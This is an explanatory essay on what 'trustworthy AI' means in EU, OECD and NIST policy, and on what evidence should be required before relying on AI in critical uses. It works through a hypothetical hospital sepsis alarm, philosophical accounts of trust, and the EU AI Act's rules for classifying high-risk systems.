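# Trustworthy AI in policy: what must be shown before an AI system is trusted in a critical use

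## What governments mean by trustworthy AI

Governments and standards bodies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. The term spread through policy from 2018 onwards, usually with a list of properties: accuracy, safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency about how the system works, and accountability for its results. The lists cover all AI, but they matter most in hospitals, power grids, transport, banking and public services, where a failure can do serious harm.

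A hypothetical hospital is about to switch on an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. The software reads each patient's records and alerts the ward when it calculates a high risk. The hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have sepsis. The alarm detects 400 of them (80%) and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 950 (10%) of the 9,500 patients without sepsis. Before the alarm goes live, the hospital's board has to decide whether doctors and nurses should act on it, and what evidence would justify a yes. The supplier will no doubt describe the alarm as trustworthy, so the board needs to know what anyone commits to by using that word.

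### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the attitude of counting on someone or something while being vulnerable to their failure. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make them deserve trust, even if nobody trusts them. Reliance is behaviour, so a nurse who acts on an alarm relies on it, whether or not the nurse trusts it.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. Suppose a botched software update leaves the alarm flagging the wrong patients. A nurse who never trusted the alarm still relies on it, drawing blood at every alert because hospital protocol requires it. A patient on the same ward has read the hospital's leaflet and trusts the alarm to catch an infection early, but doesn't rely on it, because the patient never sees an alert and so never acts on one. A week later the supplier repairs the fault and the alarm works as well as before.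 By then the staff have muted it and told patients to ignore the leaflet, so the alarm is trustworthy but nobody trusts it or relies on it.

Patients benefit from appropriate reliance, which means that staff follow the alarm when it is right and override it when it is wrong. More than two in three alerts are false, so staff would override the alarm routinely, and a nurse who treated every alert as a diagnosis would usually be mistaken.

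### How the notion entered policy

Governments began to discuss the ethics of AI in earnest after Japan put the subject high on the agenda of its G7 presidency in 2016, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ethics codes multiplied as Denmark, Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai started their own projects. Separate national codes are inconvenient for companies that sell across the EU's single market, and the Commission, the EU's executive, wanted one European text. In June 2018 it set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations.

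The group's coordinator, a lawyer, later described the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). The group worked for nine months under rules that called for consensus, so that no single interest could impose its view. On the hardest points, members often disagreed even with people from their own camp. They argued until the last hour of the last meeting over whether to treat machines with human-like general intelligence as an ethical risk.

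The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, gave trustworthy AI two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined fundamental rights, existing law and moral principles. More than 500 commenters replied. According to Smuha, many complained that the draft conflated law and ethics, which at worst looked like "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text and separate the two.

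The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 with three components instead of two. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. It must be robust both technically and socially, because well-meant systems can still do harm. The guidelines are not binding, and following them does not exempt anyone from the law. A hospital could not defend a breach of data-protection law by citing its ethics policy. The group also applied the term "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system, as well as to the software.

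The group based the ethical component on four principles drawn from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system is for, what it can do and, as far as possible, why it produced a given decision. The draft had also included a fifth principle, beneficence (doing good), which Smuha counts among the most disputed points.

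The group derived seven requirements from the principles. The draft had listed ten, which the final version mostly regrouped. It merged eight of them into four pairs (robustness with safety, for instance, and privacy with data governance) and kept transparency and accountability separate. Only societal and environmental well-being is new as a requirement. In the last chapter, the group turned the seven into a checklist of questions for developers and users. It had hoped to try the checklist on real cases before publication but ran out of time, so the trial took place afterwards, in the second half of 2019. The group presented a revised self-assessment list in July 2020.

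The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy, adopted AI principles in May 2019. They overlap with the EU's in calling for benefit to people and planet, respect for human rights and the rule of law, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Governments well beyond Europe signed up to them, including the United States. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens undue harm. The OECD is more cautious about openness than its headings suggest. Its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for those who build and run AI to give people "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", partly so that people can challenge outcomes, but to give plain information about a system's data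 only "where feasible and useful". The European Commission made a similar reservation in 2019, when it asked for explainability "to the extent possible".

The United States followed on 26 January 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use. Congress had asked for the framework in a 2020 law. NIST started from risk rather than from rights, which had been the EU group's starting point. Under the framework, an organisation works out what could go wrong, measures those risks and manages them, and doing this well should make its AI systems trustworthy. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's, so the lists share some vocabulary as well as content.

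NIST is now revising the framework, and some of the changes are political. According to a later note in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In September 2026, NIST's long-running topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still included the framework. The seven characteristics from 2023 remain in place until the revision is out, though the one on fairness seems the most likely to change.

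### The two lists side by side

The table pairs the EU group's seven requirements with the seven characteristics that NIST defines in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework. The pairing is approximate because the two bodies divide the subject differently.

| EU requirement (2019) | Plain meaning | Nearest NIST characteristic (2023) | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make their own informed choices and can supervise the system | None of its own | Human intervention comes in under "valid and reliable" and "safe" |
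| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate and repeatable, withstands attack and has a fallback | Valid and reliable | It does the intended job, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions |
| Technical robustness and safety (continued) | | Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Technical robustness and safety (continued) | | Secure and resilient | It keeps intruders out, and recovers or degrades gently after a shock |
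| Privacy and data governance | Those in charge protect personal data, check data quality and control access | Privacy-enhanced | People keep freedom from intrusion and a say over facts about themselves |
| Transparency | Records trace each decision, explanations suit their audience, and people know that they are dealing with AI | Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean |
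| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, disabled people can use it, and those affected have a voice | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Organisations look for bias in society, in data and in human judgement, and limit its harm |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on society, democracy and nature count as well | None of its own | Danger to the environment falls under "safe" |
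| Accountability | Someone answers for outcomes, auditors can inspect, and people wronged get redress | Accountable and transparent | Information about the system is available, and those responsible answer for results |

The EU list includes human oversight and effects on society at large, which have no heading of their own in NIST's list. NIST also splits one of the EU group's headings into three, which usefully separates out the simplest question, whether the system works. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, and "accountable and transparent" runs vertically beside them because it applies to them all. If the sepsis alarm missed most septic patients, it would fail at the base, and protecting privacy, treating every group alike and giving clear explanations could not make up for that.

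It is less clear how the remaining properties fit together. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", yet it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics against one another and acknowledges that they rarely all apply. Those positions are hard to reconcile unless each relevant characteristic has a minimum level that must be met regardless of trade-offs, but NIST sets no minimums and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. Some characteristics do conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, so a hospital that removes identifying details from its records may end up with an alarm that performs worse for a small group of patients. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake, and that whoever decides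 should do so openly and be able to justify the decision.

Commenters on the EU group's draft had asked what to do when requirements conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Smuha explains that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form, and that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests. The European Commission adds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. For example, if nobody on the night shift has time to check the sepsis alerts, switching the alarm on at night requires stronger evidence from other sources, such as testing.

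### The policy premise

These texts expect that people will trust AI if it is trustworthy, and adopt it if they trust it. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence stated this most directly in its 2018 draft, which said that ethical purpose and technical robustness "will generate user trust and, hence, facilitate AI's uptake". The European Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" because respect for rights is essential in itself and also helps the public accept the technology and gives European companies a brand to sell. NIST makes the first half of the argument, expecting that better risk management will enhance trustworthiness and "in turn, cultivate public trust".

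The premise helps explain why an industrial strategy contained an ethics code. It assumes that trustworthiness leads to trust and that trust leads to adoption. Both are empirical claims, and either may fail. The repaired sepsis alarm was trustworthy but went unused, and a hospital can require its staff to use an alarm they distrust. People form their attitudes from what they can see, such as a leaflet, a colleague's opinion or a few memorable mistakes, and most of the properties in the table are not visible at the bedside. Critics objected early to the premise and to the word "trust" itself, as in AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the 2018 draft.

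### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Policy writers rely heavily on openness to build trust. NIST states that transparency, by promoting understanding, "increases confidence in the AI system", and it openly bases its advice on explanations on the assumption that people perceive a system as risky because they cannot make sense of its output. That may often be true, but a doctor who fully understands the sepsis alarm, including its 950 false alerts a year, might reasonably have less confidence in it.

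Transparency means that information about a system, its data, its limits and its use is available. The board has it when the supplier discloses whose records were used to build the alarm, how often the alarm misses sepsis and which uses it was not designed for. Explainability means that people can be given reasons for a system's outputs that they can understand. For example, a doctor might ask why the alarm flagged the patient in bed 12 and learn that a rising pulse and falling blood pressure raised the score. A supplier can offer either one without the other. It might publish everything about its data and tests but sell a model so complex that nobody can say why it flagged bed 12, or it might show clear reasons beside every alert but keep its test results secret.

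Interpretability has the least settled meaning of these words. NIST uses transparency for "what happened" in the system, explainability for "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. Interpretability in this sense concerns the meaning of an output, but computer scientists more often apply the word to the model itself. They call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its workings directly, such as a scorecard that adds two points for fever and three for low blood pressure. An output can be interpretable in NIST's sense even when the model is not interpretable in the computer scientists' sense. For example, a nurse may know exactly what "high risk of sepsis" means for the next hour's work without being able to follow any of the calculation. Readers who see "interpretable" in a policy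 document or a supplier's offer should check which sense the writer means.

The EU group put most of this under its transparency requirement, which covers traceability (records of the data, the method and the decisions), explanations, and honest communication about what a system can and cannot do. The European Commission adds that an organisation should be able to explain why it deployed the system and how far the system shapes its decisions. A hospital could do this even for a model whose workings nobody can follow. As NIST points out, a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but outsiders can hardly detect these faults when a system is opaque.

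### What makes a use critical

A use of AI is critical if failure can kill people or deprive them of essential services or basic rights. The European Commission contrasts an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and concludes that the first could be supervised less stringently. The same model can have both critical and non-critical uses. For example, a hospital might also use its sepsis model to forecast how many antibiotics its pharmacy should stock, where an error would be an inconvenience that a phone call could fix.

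NIST calls for the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management where lives are at risk, and it asks developers and deployers to adjust transparency and accountability in proportion to the stakes when life or liberty is at risk. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion to its framework that would cover trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which it intends as a guide to risk management for operators. The European Commission wants outside auditors to be able to inspect AI systems where basic rights are at stake. In banking, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published a framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) that includes a "criticality assessment" and illustrative risk tiers for AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

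Grading also made it possible to move from voluntary guidance to law. Smuha recounts that in June 2019 the same EU expert group recommended that policymakers consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect human lives. The EU later adopted binding duties that rise with risk in its AI Act. The sepsis alarm is critical on the first ground, danger to life. It misses 100 septic patients a year, and each time, staff on a busy ward may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

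## Stating who is to trust what, and for which task

A testable claim that an AI system is trustworthy specifies who will rely on it, which version they will use, for what task, under what conditions, and what standard it must meet. The hospital's board cannot check the supplier's claim that its sepsis alarm is trustworthy, because the claim leaves out who would rely on the alarm, for what, and how often it may fail.

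People already trust software they know well for some tasks and not for others. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) quotes the researcher Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and crash on long ones, and was wary of it after every upgrade. A single score for his trust would have meant little. Trust in AI also varies with the system, the person and the context, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026).

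Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, wants suppliers to state a system's intended purpose in more precise, testable terms. On Ferrario's account, a system deserves trust if it meets documented commitments on accuracy, fairness and so on that fit its intended function. The claim should also specify the system's version, because suppliers update their software and someone will later have to decide whether the updated alarm is still the one the board assessed.

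Such claims take work to write because legal duties do not translate directly into software requirements. Developers struggled to turn the EU's data-protection law into technical choices. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) expect similar trouble with the AI Act and propose a shared vocabulary for recording which legal principles each function of a system supports and which it may harm.

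### One alarm, four claims

A nurse, a patient, the hospital and a regulator would each fill in the five parts differently. The version number and thresholds in the table are invented.

| Who relies | Claim to test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | When version 4.1 flags an adult on a general ward whose readings are less than four hours old, at least one alert in four is real sepsis | Alerts from similar wards, checked against the final diagnosis, with a note of when alerts are usually false |
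| Patient | If I develop sepsis on this ward, at any hour, staff using version 4.1 will treat me at least as early as they would have without it | Time to treatment with and without the alarm, including for patients it missed and for patients like me |
| Hospital | Over a year of 10,000 admissions, with present staffing, version 4.1 detects at least 80% of septic patients and raises at most 1,000 false alerts | A trial run on the hospital's own patients, and a count of the staff hours that false alerts cost |
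| Regulator | Any hospital that runs version 4.1 as instructed gets the performance that the supplier declares, and the remaining risk is one that the law accepts | The supplier's test records from several hospitals, its risk analysis, and reports of failures after sale |

The alarm's alerts pass the nurse's test, because 400 of the 1,350 it gives each year (30%) are right. But the nurse also relies on the absence of an alert, and 100 of the 8,650 patients the alarm never flags (about one in 87) have sepsis. The claim that this rate is low enough to justify skipping a routine check is separate and needs its own standard.

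The nurse would also benefit from knowing which alerts to believe. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss but right more often about some kinds of cases than others. If an explanation shows users this pattern, they can predict when the model will be right, even though its accuracy has not changed. Similarly, a nurse who knew that alerts just after surgery were usually false could use the alarm better without any change to the software.

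The hospital's claim can be true while the patient's is false. Suppose the alarm detects 340 of 400 septic medical patients but only 60 of 100 septic surgical patients. It still detects 80% of cases overall, as the hospital claims, but it misses 40% of the surgical cases, and staff who assume that no alarm means no sepsis may treat those patients later than before. The hospital also cannot take a lack of complaints as a sign that patients are satisfied. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* points out that patients in emergencies may "trust" simply because they have no choice. The review suggests aiming for safe, reliable and fair AI in that setting, rather than for trust.

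The four parties also have access to different evidence. Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways to learn about a system from its behaviour: expert opinion, records from real use, and test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers. Most patients have to rely on expert opinion. The hospital can collect records from use, which are realistic, but it can't choose which cases turn up. A regulator can ask for a test set aimed at one claim, such as equal performance across ethnic groups, but test cases represent real use imperfectly.

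### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

People rely on machines, but philosophers dispute whether people can also trust them. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. As Jacovi and colleagues report it, if a stool we rely on to hold our weight breaks, we may be hurt and annoyed, but the stool has not betrayed us in the way a friend who passes on a secret has.

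According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), philosophers widely accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". The paper gives an alarm clock and a climber's rope as examples of things we merely rely on. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, though many think it involves motives. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute retells an example from the philosopher Potter, in which a sexist employer treats female staff well only out of fear of legal sanctions. The staff may find this employer reliable, but they have no reason to call the employer trustworthy.

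*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this reasoning to AI by dividing "A trusts B to do X" into five conditions. A is confident that B will do X, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and expects B to act from the right motive, either goodwill towards A or a commitment to do what B ought to do. AI can meet the first three conditions, since a passenger in a self-driving car may be confident in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. It can't meet the last two, because it has no feelings and can't be held responsible for its actions. AI does satisfy a "rational" account of trust, which drops those two conditions and treats trust as a prediction about behaviour, but Ryan classes such prediction as reliance rather than trust.

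The philosophers Simion and Kelp reject the argument's assumption that motive and betrayal are part of trust. In their reply to critics, *Trustworthy AI*, they observe that people think they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that hasn't passed a safety test in years. If only things that can betray us can be trusted, all these people are mistaken, and defenders of that theory have to explain why. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their view, a machine's obligations come from its functions, which are what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully, so a sepsis alarm would have an obligation to detect sepsis.

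Ordinary speech is weak evidence here, since people also talk about printers as if they had feelings. The appeal to functions has a worse problem. If an insurer commissioned software to reject as many valid claims as possible, software that did so consistently would fulfil its function, yet claimants would have every reason to distrust it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) defends this kind of distrust. Good design should not persuade people to trust a system when they have reason to believe that others are using it against their interests.

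Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" but narrow it. In their account, to trust an AI model is to expect it to keep a specific "contract", which can be any useful commitment, such as being accurate for adult patients or not discriminating by race. They define the terms as follows:

- A model M is trustworthy to a contract C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- A person H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H sees no risk, there is no trust.
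- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

The contract has to be explicit, or users may rely on a promise the developer never made. The five-part claim is a contract in this sense, and it includes the party and the conditions.

The third definition can be tested by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. If trust barely changes, it comes from something else, such as an attractive screen. Jacovi and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. The hospital could run the experiment safely on old patient records, with nurses in a training room. Trust can be unwarranted even when the alarm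 is good, and staff whose confidence came from the screen would not notice if the alarm later got worse. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for testing this are underdeveloped.

Ryan and Jacovi's group disagree less than their titles suggest, since both hold that AI has no intentions of its own. Jacovi's group uses the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI anyway, and "reliance" where people don't. Ryan also calls the second attitude reliance, but considers the attribution of intentions a mistake and calls the result misplaced trust. The board would test the alarm the same way on either view. The disagreement matters more after a failure, when someone has to answer for it.

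### The people behind the system

Ryan's most practical objection is that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. If the alarm misses a patient who then dies, the family can't call the software to account. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, therefore treats "trust in AI" as a metaphor. On this view, trust should be placed in the developers, the organisations that introduce a tool and the clinicians who use it, and the tool itself should be described as reliable. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for childbirth, however, accepts that people may call a technology trustworthy as an indirect way of saying that they believe in the people and processes behind it.

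Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, take a middle position: trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and machines, never to the machine alone. Such a network can include institutions. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, argue that trusting an institution involves more than finding it reliable. In their example, a patient may find a hospital's procedures complete and up to date but still not trust the hospital, because the patient doubts that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures.

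This view fits the patient's situation better than any account of trust in software, because patients deal with the staff, not the alarm. It also explains why a supplier's reputation may reassure a nurse who has seen no test results. Jacovi and colleagues count that reassurance as trust between people and say their test for warranted trust does not apply to it. But conscientious staff with a poor alarm will still miss septic patients, so someone has to test the software too, whatever the board decides to call it.

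### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU's AI Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned uses whose risks were "unacceptable". For high-risk systems, it required the risk left after all safety measures to be "acceptable". An assessment before sale was meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and in many cases suppliers could carry it out themselves.

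An engineer can calculate that the sepsis alarm misses 100 of 500 patients, but deciding whether that is "acceptable" requires a value judgement. The proposal left such judgements mostly to developers and other experts, and defined no role for the people a system's decisions would affect. Laux and colleagues also object to drawing a sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems before sale, because they think trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

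Laux and colleagues also question whether regulation can produce trust at all. The UK once tried to raise trust in animal research by requiring detailed annual reports to Parliament, but this seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. In April 2022, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases for work on trust in AI in the public sector. They found 541 papers and kept 71, of which 38 were mainly normative (about what ought to be done) and 33 mainly empirical. Only nine of the empirical papers examined what shapes citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI.

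The results of those nine papers are mixed. In one American experiment, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from human experts, and making the algorithm more transparent had little effect. In another, people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm. In a Japanese study of care planning, people trusted AI-assisted plans more when told that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that none of these results generalises, and report that none of the studies had EU citizens as participants. The review therefore shows that nobody knew whether the Act would make Europeans trust AI. It does not show that the Act would fail, and it contains little about private banks or power companies.

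Three papers from 2026 add to this complaint. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* argues that a compliance-based approach puts the views of institutions and developers ahead of those of users and communities. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* finds no systematic account of trust in the Act, and only a brief borrowed definition in the 2019 guidelines that preceded it. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the Act has no explicit policy goal for human trust.

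Ho and Caals offer the best defence of the Act. Nobody has time to investigate every system, so in practice people rely on signs that someone competent has done so. They call these signs "proxies of trustworthiness", and read the Act as a way of producing them and dividing the checking among suppliers, users and public authorities. Higher risks call for different proxies. Where the usual ones are inadequate, as when a supplier tries out a new system under a regulator's supervision, the Act provides for special arrangements from which the authorities can learn. On this reading, the lack of a theory of trust matters less, because the Act is meant to give people reliable signs to go by. The Act also requires monitoring after sale and a new assessment after substantial changes, which partly answers the complaint about a one-off verdict.

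The defence works only if the proxies accurately reflect the facts. The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose for trust can be adapted to test whether the alarm would lose its certificate if it got much worse. Laux and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. Under the 2021 proposal, the outside assessors, called notified bodies, charged fees to the companies they assessed, and those companies could apparently choose their assessor. This gave assessors hoping for repeat business a motive to be lenient. Laux and colleagues conclude that independent and impartial assessors are essential, and Ho and Caals's argument depends on them just as much.

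### Whether trust is worth pursuing

In April 2019, the month the final guidelines appeared, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, accused Europe of "ethics washing" in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story, and complained that the group had given up its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have declared off limits. His examples included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

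Later events weaken this charge. The voluntary guidelines did not prevent binding rules, and the AI Act bans some social scoring, though it exempts military systems. The charge still applies to any supplier that advertises trustworthiness without saying what it promises. According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, critics of medical AI similarly object that the notion of trust makes machines sound human and lends itself to ethics-washing.

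The more recent paper summarised in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* accepts that AI can be trustworthy but argues, for three reasons, that designers should not aim for trust. Trust depends on many influences that have little to do with how good a system is. Some common methods of fostering it are ethically questionable. And people who trust a system may stop monitoring it, even though its risks are considerable and in many cases largely unknown. If this is right, trust in AI is worth having only where it leads people to use a good system well, and is otherwise a hazard.

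Writers on medical ethics often value trust both as a means and for its own sake, but their reasons apply to trust in doctors. Such trust helps patients to speak openly about their symptoms, and it reflects a doctor's duty of loyalty to them. A patient's trust in the alarm software adds little to their care, because the alarm reads the same records whether or not the patient trusts it. Some distrust may even help. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* observes that distrust channelled through proper oversight can prevent misbehaviour and keep institutions in check.

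### What the positions change in practice

If Ryan is right, the hospital should remove the phrase "trustworthy AI" from its patient leaflet. The leaflet should say instead that software helps staff look for sepsis and misses one case in five, and it should name the department responsible for the software's use. Those who think trust is placed in people and institutions would also want the board to examine the supplier's record and staff's willingness to report mistakes.

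The contractual view has more effect on the purchase agreement. The supplier would commit to the hospital's five-part claim, agree to a remedy if version 4.1 fell short, and list the uses its commitment doesn't cover. Before launch, the hospital would run the training-room experiment to test whether nurses trust the alarm less when it gets worse.

To address Laux and colleagues' critique, the board would have patients' representatives help decide whether 100 missed cases and 950 false alerts a year are acceptable, and would reconsider the question at fixed intervals. A board persuaded by Ho and Caals could accept an outside certificate instead of repeating every test, after asking who paid the assessor and what would cause the certificate to lapse.

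A hospital that values trust only as a means to other ends would measure the alarm's success by how often nurses act on correct alerts and override false ones, rather than by how much staff trust it. If Paaßen and colleagues are right about healthy distrust, a patient who objects to the alarm also needs someone to complain to who has the authority to change how the ward uses it.

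## Finding out which rules apply to a critical use

The hospital's board can write its own claim for the sepsis alarm, but the law may already set part of the standard. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use and places binding duties on those who sell and use the riskier ones, though most of these duties have not started yet. The United States has no comparable statute, so an American hospital would look to older medical device laws, sector regulators and voluntary guidance. The board should classify the alarm before it plans any tests, because the classification determines what evidence the supplier must produce and when.

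### The product route

The Act distinguishes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The first check is whether the use is legal. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the recognition of emotions in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. A sepsis alarm is clearly outside all nine bans.

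Article 6 then gives two routes into the high-risk category. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reprints the article as it has stood since July 2026. The first route runs through product-safety law, and a system takes it only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The system is itself a product under one of the EU safety laws that Annex I of the Act lists (on medical devices, toys or lifts, for instance), or its purpose is to serve as a safety component of such a product.
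2. Under that safety law, the product must undergo an assessment by an outside body before sale.

The second condition excludes products that safety law treats as low-risk, such as the simplest medical devices. Since July 2026, it has also excluded products that need the outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of radio frequencies.

Which rules apply depends largely on the term "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined when it amended the Act. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

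That last exception matters because suppliers decide what purpose to declare. A company might market the software that steadies a surgical robot's arm as a convenience for surgeons, but it would still be a safety component because a fault could injure the patient. The recital (explanatory paragraph) on the new definition is mostly about the supplier's declared purpose and barely covers the consequences of failure. A supplier who reads only the recital could easily misclassify a product.

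### The list of sensitive uses

The second route is a list, Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is on the list only if its purpose matches one of the specific entries under these headings. The entries closest to hospitals, power grids, transport, banking and public services are:

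- safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- systems with which public authorities, or others acting for them, decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them
- systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud
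- systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance
- systems that rank emergency calls, dispatch ambulances, police or firefighters, or sort emergency patients by urgency

The entries are narrower than the headings suggest. The list includes a bank's credit scoring but not its fraud detection, even though a false fraud alert can lock a customer out of an account. Trains and aircraft are missing because the Act leaves them largely to their own safety laws. Medical diagnosis is also missing, but it reaches the high-risk category through the product route.

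The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. It must consider, among other things, whether people can realistically opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easily a bad outcome can be undone. Harm to health, safety or basic rights never counts as easy to undo.

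### The exemptions

A system on the list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions, which a welfare office can illustrate:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming forms by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a decision letter.
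- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless someone properly reviews it. An example is a check on whether one branch refuses more claims than the others.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating a claimant's documents.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data-protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A tool that scores claimants by income, household and past claims almost certainly profiles them.

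Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. Those who claim one must record their reasons before sale, enter the system in an EU database, and show the record to a national authority on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. These duties are a fairly weak check, since an authority may never ask for the record, but the database at least shows authorities which systems to look at.

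The exemptions apply only to systems listed in Annex III. The sepsis alarm is classified as high-risk by the product route, so its supplier could not avoid that classification by pointing out that doctors make the final decision.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but it did not release its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) advises any company that departs from them to keep a written record of its reasons. Consultation closed on 23 July. The Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but it had apparently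 not appeared by early December. The draft predates the July amendment, so readers should check what it says about safety components against the new definition.

### The duties, and who bears them

Articles 9 to 15 contain the core requirements for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with the changes marked. In brief, the articles require:

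- Article 9: a risk-management process that runs throughout the system's life and brings the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, down to an acceptable level
- Article 10: relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, with checks for bias
- Article 11: technical documentation, complete before sale and kept up to date
- Article 12: automatic logs of what the system does
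- Article 13: instructions that tell deployers what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it fails
- Article 14: a design that lets people supervise the system, override it and stop it
- Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

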